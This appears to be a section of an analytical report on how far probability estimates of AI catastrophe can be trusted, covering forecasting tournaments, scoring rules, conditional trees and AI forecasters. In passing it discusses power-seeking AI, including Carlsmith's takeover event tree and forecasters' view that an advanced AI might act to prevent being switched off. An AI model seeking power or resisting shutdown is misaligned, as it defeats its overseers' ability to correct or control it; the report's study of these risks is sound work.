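Part of the reason the correlation is weak is that accuracy scores reflect luck as well as skill. The correlation researchers observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from skill. If the true correlation is 0.3, the observed one will be about 0.21 when half the variation comes from skill and 0.09 when only a tenth does. With 169 participants, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a real link could easily go undetected. Nobody has published the share that comes from skill for these 38 questions, but the accuracy of the best and worst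 participant groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

Many of the 38 questions also had little to do with AI, covering topics such as hydrogen prices, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. A more basic problem is that people who were worried about AI and people who weren't often made similar forecasts for the near future. If both groups gave an event a 30% chance, the outcome can't show which group forecasts better, however many such questions resolve.

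Over a short period, a worse forecaster can get a better score. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a world in which a large disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance of no disaster in ten years, and in that case a forecaster who always said 0% scores better than one who correctly said 2%.

The experts, who were also more worried, did better than the superforecasters on the four AI results in the previous section. This gives only limited support to their risk estimates, because those questions tested beliefs about the speed of AI progress, and speed explains only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised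 theirs from 2% to 6%. So a superforecaster who accepted fast progress would still give a far lower estimate than a typical expert. The two groups also disagreed about what happens after AGI, which none of the 38 questions covered.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The results will provide more evidence about speed and perhaps some about dangerous behaviour, and they will allow a comparison over eight years instead of three.

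### No verdict and no prize

Even waiting until 2100 would not help much if humanity survives, because both groups expected survival. The experts, who put the risk at 3%, gave survival a 97% chance, and the superforecasters, who put it at 0.38%, gave survival 99.62%. Someone who started out trusting both groups equally would then give the experts a 49.3% chance of having been right and the superforecasters 50.7%. For the final estimates in the eight-week project, 20% and 0.12%, the split would be 44% to 56%.

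Weather forecasters had the advantage of many similar cases with quick answers, whereas extinction can happen at most once. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, two of whom helped organise the tournament, had warned beforehand in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

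There is little evidence on long-range forecasting in general. *Hurdles of using forecasting* quotes Philip Tetlock's 2015 view that nobody had shown they could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. It also cites later work in which experts predicted slow-moving political matters 25 years ahead with a Brier score of 0.07. That low score doesn't necessarily show skill, because someone who always states the base rate will also score about 0.07 on events that happen 8% of the time.

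Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. In the unequal-penalty formula from the section on conditions, w is the weight on a missed event. If the event kills everyone, nobody will be left to impose a penalty for missing it, so w is 0 and the best report is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. An ordinary scoring rule would therefore reward forecasters for reporting no risk.

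The tournament avoided this by paying for "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what other participants will say. Within both groups, the people who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. That would be a good reason to lower the estimates if people who predict others' views well also predict the future well, but nobody can yet show that they do over such a long period. The superforecasters' lead also came entirely from predicting each other, which may only show that they know each other well.

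### Which past cases, and which event

A doctor can look up the base rate of pneumonia, but there is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe. In the eight-week project, the two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so the sudden extinction of humanity is unlikely. The worried group reasoned that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached most continents and the large mammals there died out. Both observations are true, but they lead to very different estimates. The sceptics were also more inclined to doubt theoretical arguments with several steps.

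The definition of the event is almost as unsettled. The eight-week project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which required the world economy or population to stay below a very low level for at least a million years. This definition is precise, but nobody could confirm a collapse for a million years. The researchers' survey left "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" for each respondent to interpret. One reader of the project's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI, so the same person could honestly give two numbers that differ by a factor of five, depending on which event they were estimating.

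The gap between the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is largely a disagreement about dates, and much of it can disappear when the event and the deadline change. When the same 22 people considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

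### Warnings that change the outcome

Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the project, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. They had become more hopeful about the response to the risk, but their view of the technology may not have changed.

A single estimate combines the risk under each government response with the chance of that response. For example, two people might agree that AI carries a 20% risk if governments do nothing and a 2% risk if they act well. One thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will act well, and gets 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. The other thinks the chance is 50%, and gets 11%. They will seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, although their estimates differ only because they disagree about what governments will do.

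If people heed a warning about AI and no catastrophe follows, the outcome looks the same as if the warning had been wrong. Doctors face the same difficulty when treatment saves a patient whose death they had forecast. Asking for the risk "if nobody does anything" separates the danger from the response, but the answer can't be scored because some people will respond.

### Who gains from a high number or a low one

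Every group that estimates the danger has something to gain from its answer. An employee whose savings are in an AI company's shares has reason to hope the risk is low, and to say so. But a high estimate also makes the company's technology seem powerful, and it could lead to strict rules that might burden smaller rivals more than the company itself. Amodei's range of 10 to 25% could be a statement against his own interest, an advertisement or what he thinks, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

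People who study or campaign against AI risk have the opposite incentive, because a negligible risk would leave them without a job. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, helped pay for the survey of researchers. It also funded the eight-week project, and its staff suggested some of the worried participants. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics say that effective altruism's preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little need to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents so that unconcerned people would take part too. A researcher who gives absurdly high figures may also lose the respect of colleagues, which limits exaggeration.

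Critics have reputations at stake too. Someone who has spent years calling the risk science fiction would find it embarrassing to estimate it at 5%. Superforecasters are known for sober judgment, so one who gave a high chance of human extinction might look foolish to the others. One of the most informative questions in the eight-week project, for both groups, was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly because people trust their peers to notice new evidence, but it could also come from a wish to fit in.

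Officials who ignore a warning that comes true will take the blame, which favours high estimates. Officials who impose costly rules against a danger that never appears will also take some blame. Which mistake they fear more may depend on the last failure, as with the American intelligence agencies.

The unequal-penalty formula gives a rough idea of how much incentives could explain. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 0.38% and thinks a missed extinction is eight times as bad as a false alarm would report 3%. Someone who believes the risk is 3% but dreads ridicule for a false alarm eight times as much as missing an extinction would report 0.38%. Incentives of a plausible size could therefore produce the whole gap between the tournament's two groups. To explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%, the factor would have to be about 200, which is implausible, so those 22 people evidently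 held different beliefs.

None of this shows who is right. NASA's managers had a launch schedule to protect when they put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, but Feynman refuted them with the engines' test record and the history of earlier rockets, not by pointing out their motive. People's motives are a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but they don't settle whether the arguments are right.

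### Engineers and new machines

Of the five professions, the nearest match is an engineer judging a new system, for which there is no record of past cases. The best-known estimates of AI risk even have the same form as a reactor engineer's event tree. Hadshar lists the first four steps of one by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, for the period up to 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically: 65%.
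- There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of those in use then seek power in ways that do great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

The chance of all four is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 13.5%. Carlsmith's final estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2070 was 5%. A sceptic who halved each of the four numbers would get 0.8% instead of 13.5%, without sounding extreme about any single step. The method can also miss paths to catastrophe. The tree has no branch for people who deliberately use AI to build a weapon, just as the reactor study had none for a tsunami.

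Engineers at least had tested some of the parts. They can estimate precisely how often a pump fails from thousands of starts, but nobody has a comparable record for any of Carlsmith's steps. A pump also behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, whereas some of the tournament's forecasters argued that an advanced AI might act to prevent people from switching it off. And engineers learn from disasters. The Shuttle's risk fell in steps after two accidents exposed its causes, but that kind of learning isn't possible if people can't recover from the first accident.

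The match is also incomplete because the risk depends so much on what companies and governments do. Tetlock's overconfident political experts are a better comparison for that part of the estimate. Anyone estimating the chance of AI catastrophe has to predict both how an untested machine will behave and how politics will develop over the long term, and people have a poor record of predicting either.

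New rockets fail more often than engineers' models predict, and NASA's managers were wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. This record suggests that new AI systems will have more faults than their builders expect. It is much weaker evidence about whether a fault will kill billions of people, because the engineers and managers were mostly judging whether their own machine would work. It is therefore a weak reason to think that estimates of AI catastrophe are too low. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, which can mean overstating an unlikely disaster as easily as dismissing one.

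### Whether to use the numbers at all

There is a strong case for not using such figures. They have no track record, a change of format moved the public's answers by a factor of almost a million, and definitions differ between surveys. *Hurdles of using forecasting* adds that probabilities work only if the truth is among the possibilities people have considered, and that with AI it may not be. It points out that most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models.

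Estimates also lose their warnings as people repeat them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study of scientific research, uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters as its "gold standard", while warning that they may be wrong. The results of such a calculation depend on whether it uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. People may next quote the 10% that language models give when asked.

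The best-known reply, from AI Impacts, is that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up AI or regulate it is betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. Even if it refuses to state a probability, it acts as though the probability were above or below some level. Likewise, a bridge player who stops at nine tricks has judged that ten are not likely enough, with or without a number in mind. *Hurdles of using forecasting* makes a similar point about scenario planning, which may depend even more on the planners' idea of what could happen and is no better at showing when that idea was wrong.

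This reply is right about decisions, but its defenders sometimes overstate what it proves. A government may reject a safety rule because it thinks the risk is low or because it thinks the rule wouldn't work. Even if a choice implies some probability, that doesn't make anyone's stated probability accurate. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and would often prefer that people respond with urgent study than act on the exact figures.

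A decision usually depends on whether the risk is above or below a threshold. Suppose that a safety rule would halve the risk of extinction, and that people would accept its cost to remove a 0.1% chance of extinction. The rule is then worth having if the risk is above 0.2%, and both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3% are above that. In surveys during the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. One sceptic in the eight-week project thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

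If the rule cost ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 2%. The rule would then be justified on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. Averaging the two estimates would produce an answer, but it would hide the disagreement that the decision depends on.

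## Ways to supply feedback and incentives for judgments of AI risk

Researchers have tried several ways to give people who judge AI risk the feedback and incentives they lack. Most rely on questions that can be scored, so it helps to know first how much a score on forecasts of small probabilities can show.

### The arithmetic of small probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and none of them happens. If each event's true probability were p, the chance of none happening would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

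| True probability of each event | Chance that none of 100 happens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

None of the 100 events happened, which fits the forecaster's 1% but hardly fits 5%. A probability of 0.1% fits about 2.5 times better than 1%, but that is only weak evidence that the forecaster was too worried. The record would need about 330 such events, none of which happened, for 0.1% to fit twenty times better. If just one of the 100 events had happened, the evidence would have favoured 1% over 0.1% by about four to one.

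A long record of estimates can expose gross exaggeration or neglect. Someone who says 20% a hundred times and sees no events was exaggerating. Someone who sees two events after saying 0.01% a hundred times was neglecting a danger, because if those estimates were right, luck would produce such a record only about once in 20,000 times. But estimates that are ten times too high or too low can go undetected over a hundred questions.

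The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI seldom are. By the formula in the section on AI progress, 100 questions with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair carry about as much information as nine independent ones. If nine independent events each have a 5% probability, there is a 63% chance that none of them happens. So even if none of the events in 100 correlated questions happened, that might not rule out a true probability as high as 5% for each.

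### Earlier events that people can check

One way to get more questions is to ask about events that would happen on the way to a catastrophe or make one seem more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute did this between May 2022 and October 2023 (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events they considered at least 10% likely that would substantially change this estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with rules for deciding what had happened.

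A conditional tree commits people in advance to how they will respond to an event, because their estimates for the branches, weighted by probability, must average to their original estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1%, gives a warning event a 10% chance, and would raise the estimate to 5.5% if it happened. The estimate must then fall to 0.5% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. The likelier an event is, the lower the limit on how far it can raise the estimate. This forecaster couldn't go above 10% after the warning, since a tenth of anything higher would exceed the original 1%. The survey software checked answers for such inconsistencies and asked people to revise them.

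McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each question was by how much learning its answer was expected to shift a person's estimate, as a percentage of the largest possible shift. Up to eight superforecasters rated some of the questions from the interviews and ten popular questions from forecasting websites. The table shows a selection.

| Question | Deadline | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
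| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or free movement | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers spend over $5 million trying to disable an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Best of the popular questions, on progress in aligning very capable AI | 2030 | 0.28% |
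| Popular question on language models playing chess | 2030 | 0.00% |

Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This shows that the interviews found questions that people say would change their estimates, but not that people would actually change them, or change them in the right direction. The revenue question may test this. The superforecasters said that a "yes" would multiply their estimates of extinction by 2.5 on average, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. If revenue keeps growing that fast, researchers can ask the same people in 2030 whether they raised their estimates.

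Even a dramatic event might leave the two groups in this study far apart. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a separate group of 11 worried experts put it at 16.8%. If AI systems cut many people off from money or voting, the superforecasters would multiply their estimates by an average of 13.4 and the experts by 1.9. That would bring the estimates to roughly 3.4% and 32%, narrowing the difference from 67-fold to about tenfold. The averages are fragile because one strongly affected respondent had a large influence on this question's rating.

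In the eight-week project that brought worried and sceptical people together, the two groups also found different questions most informative. The worried group's were about research on aligning AI with human aims, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI was seeking power in harmful ways. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI's abilities mattered little to either group, though forecasters get the quickest feedback on those subjects.

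A small pilot that METR ran with the institute found the same split between speed and danger. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, with medians of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When they supposed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so that result would settle most of their disagreement about speed. But they also disagreed about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling or halving within a year, where the experts' medians were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised these estimates when they supposed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap did not close.

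Conditional trees take a lot of work. Experts willingly sat for interviews but were much less keen to rate the questions, because each one requires two careful probability estimates. A tree also needs questions that resolve within a year or two to give regular feedback, but the first deadlines in this one come around 2030. The institute has posted four of the most informative questions on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast them and say how each would affect the chance of extinction.

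### Predicting other people's predictions

No scoring rule can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so some researchers reward people for predicting each other's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully, your best guess of its answer is your own best guess of the truth.

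Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also win without doing the work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who share a prize only if they all predict the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all build a serious model and say 500 million. In each case, no one gains by changing only their own answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the work, the others have to do it too in order to win.

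There is a harder problem when people expect the other group to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is b, expects the other group's median to be m, and reports f. If a is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and c is the size of the prize, the forecaster wants to minimise

a(f − b)² + c(f − m)², which gives f = (ab + cm) / (a + c).

Someone who believes the risk is 5%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares equally about the truth and the prize should report 3%, or 1% if they care only about the prize. The method works best when people expect others to share their belief, but people who judge AI risk know that others disagree with them. The 2022 tournament asked people for their own estimates as well as their predictions of others' estimates. That removes the incentive to shift their own estimates towards the other group's, but leaves those estimates unrewarded.

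In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 online volunteers ten questions about the end of that month, such as the number of COVID cases and the price of oil. Volunteers were randomly assigned to three groups. The first was told that the most accurate forecasts would win $100, and the second that the prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third had the same prizes, awarded by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts instead of the middle value, the group predicting superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored on the outcomes.

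A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), points out that this did not test the central idea. The volunteers were predicting the forecasts of people they had reason to think were more skilled, so copying those people was a good way to find the truth. Two groups of equal skill that predict each other might behave differently, and skilled forecasters might be better at colluding. Karger and colleagues had two teams of strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID deaths. The teams largely agreed, but nobody can observe what each policy would have done, so the agreement doesn't show that they were right.

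Another weakness is that a forecaster gains nothing from using a fact that the other group doesn't have. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will find most facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, but it rises to 61% if each has a 1% chance. An AI company's employees may have seen tests of unreleased models that no outsider could find, and the method would reward them for forecasting as though they hadn't.

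Telling people that truthful answers are rewarded can make their answers more honest. In one experiment that the review describes, volunteers gave 44% of their earnings to charity when the money was real, while others said they would give 77% when it was not. A third group, told that a scoring method rewarded truthful answers, said 47%. The same promise might make people less likely to choose an estimate of AI risk because it sounds impressive. But the promise isn't always true, and people who find that out may stop trusting researchers. Honesty also doesn't make forecasters better informed, so those who sincerely believe a badly mistaken number will still report it.

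### Weighting people by their record

Cooke's method, which the section on engineers describes, gives experts more weight if they did well on test questions from the same field. If the method is applied to AI risk, a ten-question test can change the combined estimate by a factor of about 25. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4% and another at 20%, and their accuracy scores on the test are those from the engineering example, 0.68 and 0.014. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets 98% of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.8%. If the scores are swapped, the combined estimate is 19.6%.

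Rewarding experts for their scores on Cooke's test would be reasonable if the test measured skill at judging catastrophes. In AI, the easiest test questions to write are about benchmarks and revenue, so a panel would mostly reward people who had judged the speed of progress correctly. Cooke's test also asks for ranges around ordinary quantities, and an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time may still be unable to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions had no detectable link to estimates of long-run risk, although the test of that link was weak.

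A more defensible version would divide the estimate into steps and weight panelists separately for each. Their scores on questions about AI benchmarks could set their weights for how soon powerful AI arrives, and their scores on questions about new laws could set their weights for how governments respond. Nobody would have a score for the step from a powerful AI out of control to the death of most people, and the panel could say so. Panelists would still disagree, but a good record on one step would not give anyone more weight on the others.

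### Incidents and test results

Minor failures are more common than catastrophes, so counting them can reveal a forecaster's errors much sooner. Someone who expects ten serious AI incidents in a year and sees sixteen has probably underestimated the rate, because if the expected rate were right, sixteen or more would occur only about 5% of the time. This works only if people agree on what counts as an incident, and McCaslin and colleagues show that precise definitions are possible. In one of their questions, an event counts if AI systems in a country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Another is whether there will be two events within five years in which a major company's AI causes at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage.

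Records of smaller incidents would give more frequent feedback, but they are harder to interpret. If the number of incidents doubles while people use AI three times as much, the rate per use has fallen by a third. Unlike rainfall records, incident records may also depend on which faults in their own systems companies choose to publish. If companies start to report a larger share of their failures, the count will rise.

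Public test results avoid some of these problems. In May 2026, METR's time-horizon result for a new model nearly matched an expert panel's end-of-year forecast before the panel's survey had closed. Questions about politics can also give quick feedback. In early 2026, Metaculus asked forecasters whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May, and the answer was yes. How governments treat AI companies affects AI risk, and forecasters could check their judgment of that treatment within months.

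Neither kind of record gives the chance that an incident will turn into a catastrophe. Suppose people expect ten serious losses of control over AI in a decade. If one in 100 of these leads to a catastrophe, the risk over the decade is about 10%, and if one in 10,000 does, it is 0.1%. Counting incidents would show whether ten was a good forecast but would provide almost no evidence about what fraction of them lead to catastrophe. People can also misread a near miss, as NASA officials did with the eroded seals before the Challenger accident.

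### AI forecasting systems

By 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Some of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from forecasting websites and betting markets. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

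Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated them, but they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The AI systems can also see the market price on market questions, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The institute itself warns that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

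The objection about prices is strong, but it applies to people as well. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August did worse on market questions than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none did better. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Anyone who copied the price would have matched or beaten nearly everybody, so these questions can't show whether a forecaster has independent judgment.

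Metaculus's tournaments avoid both problems. Ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same new questions as the AI systems, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the AI team's probability for what happened, divided by the Pros'. A score of −20 means that if the Pros gave 60% to the actual outcome, the AI team typically gave about 49%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these averages for a team of the ten best AI systems:

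| Season | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so a small lead for either side could have gone undetected. The Pros still did better individually, with nine of the ten beating every individual AI system in spring and four doing so in summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a skilled forecaster who had said a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans now thinks they are close. The author works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the evidence from Metaculus supports the same conclusion.

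Being level on ordinary questions doesn't make these systems good judges of AI risk. Around November 2025, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?". The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement. Conditional trees consist entirely of such questions. A tree with ten yes-or-no events has 1,024 branches, too many for a person to fill in, so AI systems could make large trees practical if they became good at conditional questions.

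Decisions about AI policy are also difficult because they depend on what a policy would cause. Governments are more likely to order people to wear masks when many are dying, so a good forecaster might expect more deaths if there is a mask rule, even if masks save lives. Likewise, governments may be more likely to restrict AI when it looks dangerous, so restrictions and disasters could go together even if the restrictions help. Researchers can't rerun history to check a causal forecast, so the institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Success there would be encouraging, though the real world is much harder to predict.

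AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress, perhaps partly because they follow the same advice. In its standard instructions, Metaculus reminds its own AI forecasters that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. This is sensible for most questions but a handicap on questions about AI benchmarks. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing forecasts made with and without the reminder on both kinds of question.

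### Reading a stated probability

Readers can't check a claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, but they can ask about the forecaster's record. "A good forecaster" may mean someone with a thousand scored forecasts or someone who was right about one famous event. It also matters how small the forecast probabilities were. Someone who has never said less than 5% on a scored question has no record at 0.1%, and a few dozen forecasts at 1% can't show whether that person's 0.1% should be 1%. If there is no record, readers can judge only the arguments, without giving the number much weight.

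It also matters what kind of question the record covers. A superforecaster's record is mostly on world events within a year, which gives some reason to trust their forecasts of how governments will behave in the near future. An AI researcher's record may be on benchmarks, which gives some reason to trust their forecasts of how soon powerful AI will arrive. Neither record covers what such an AI would do, and extending confidence from one kind of question to another requires a separate argument.

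Finally, an interviewer can ask forecasters what would have changed their estimate. Someone who said 10% in 2022 and still says 10% may have weighed four years of evidence and found that it balanced out, or may have ignored it. Forecasters who have thought about the evidence should be able to name an event that would have raised their number and say how likely they thought it was. They should also have lowered their number if the event didn't happen. For example, if they would have gone from 10% to 20% after an event they gave a 20% chance, they should be at 7.5% without it.
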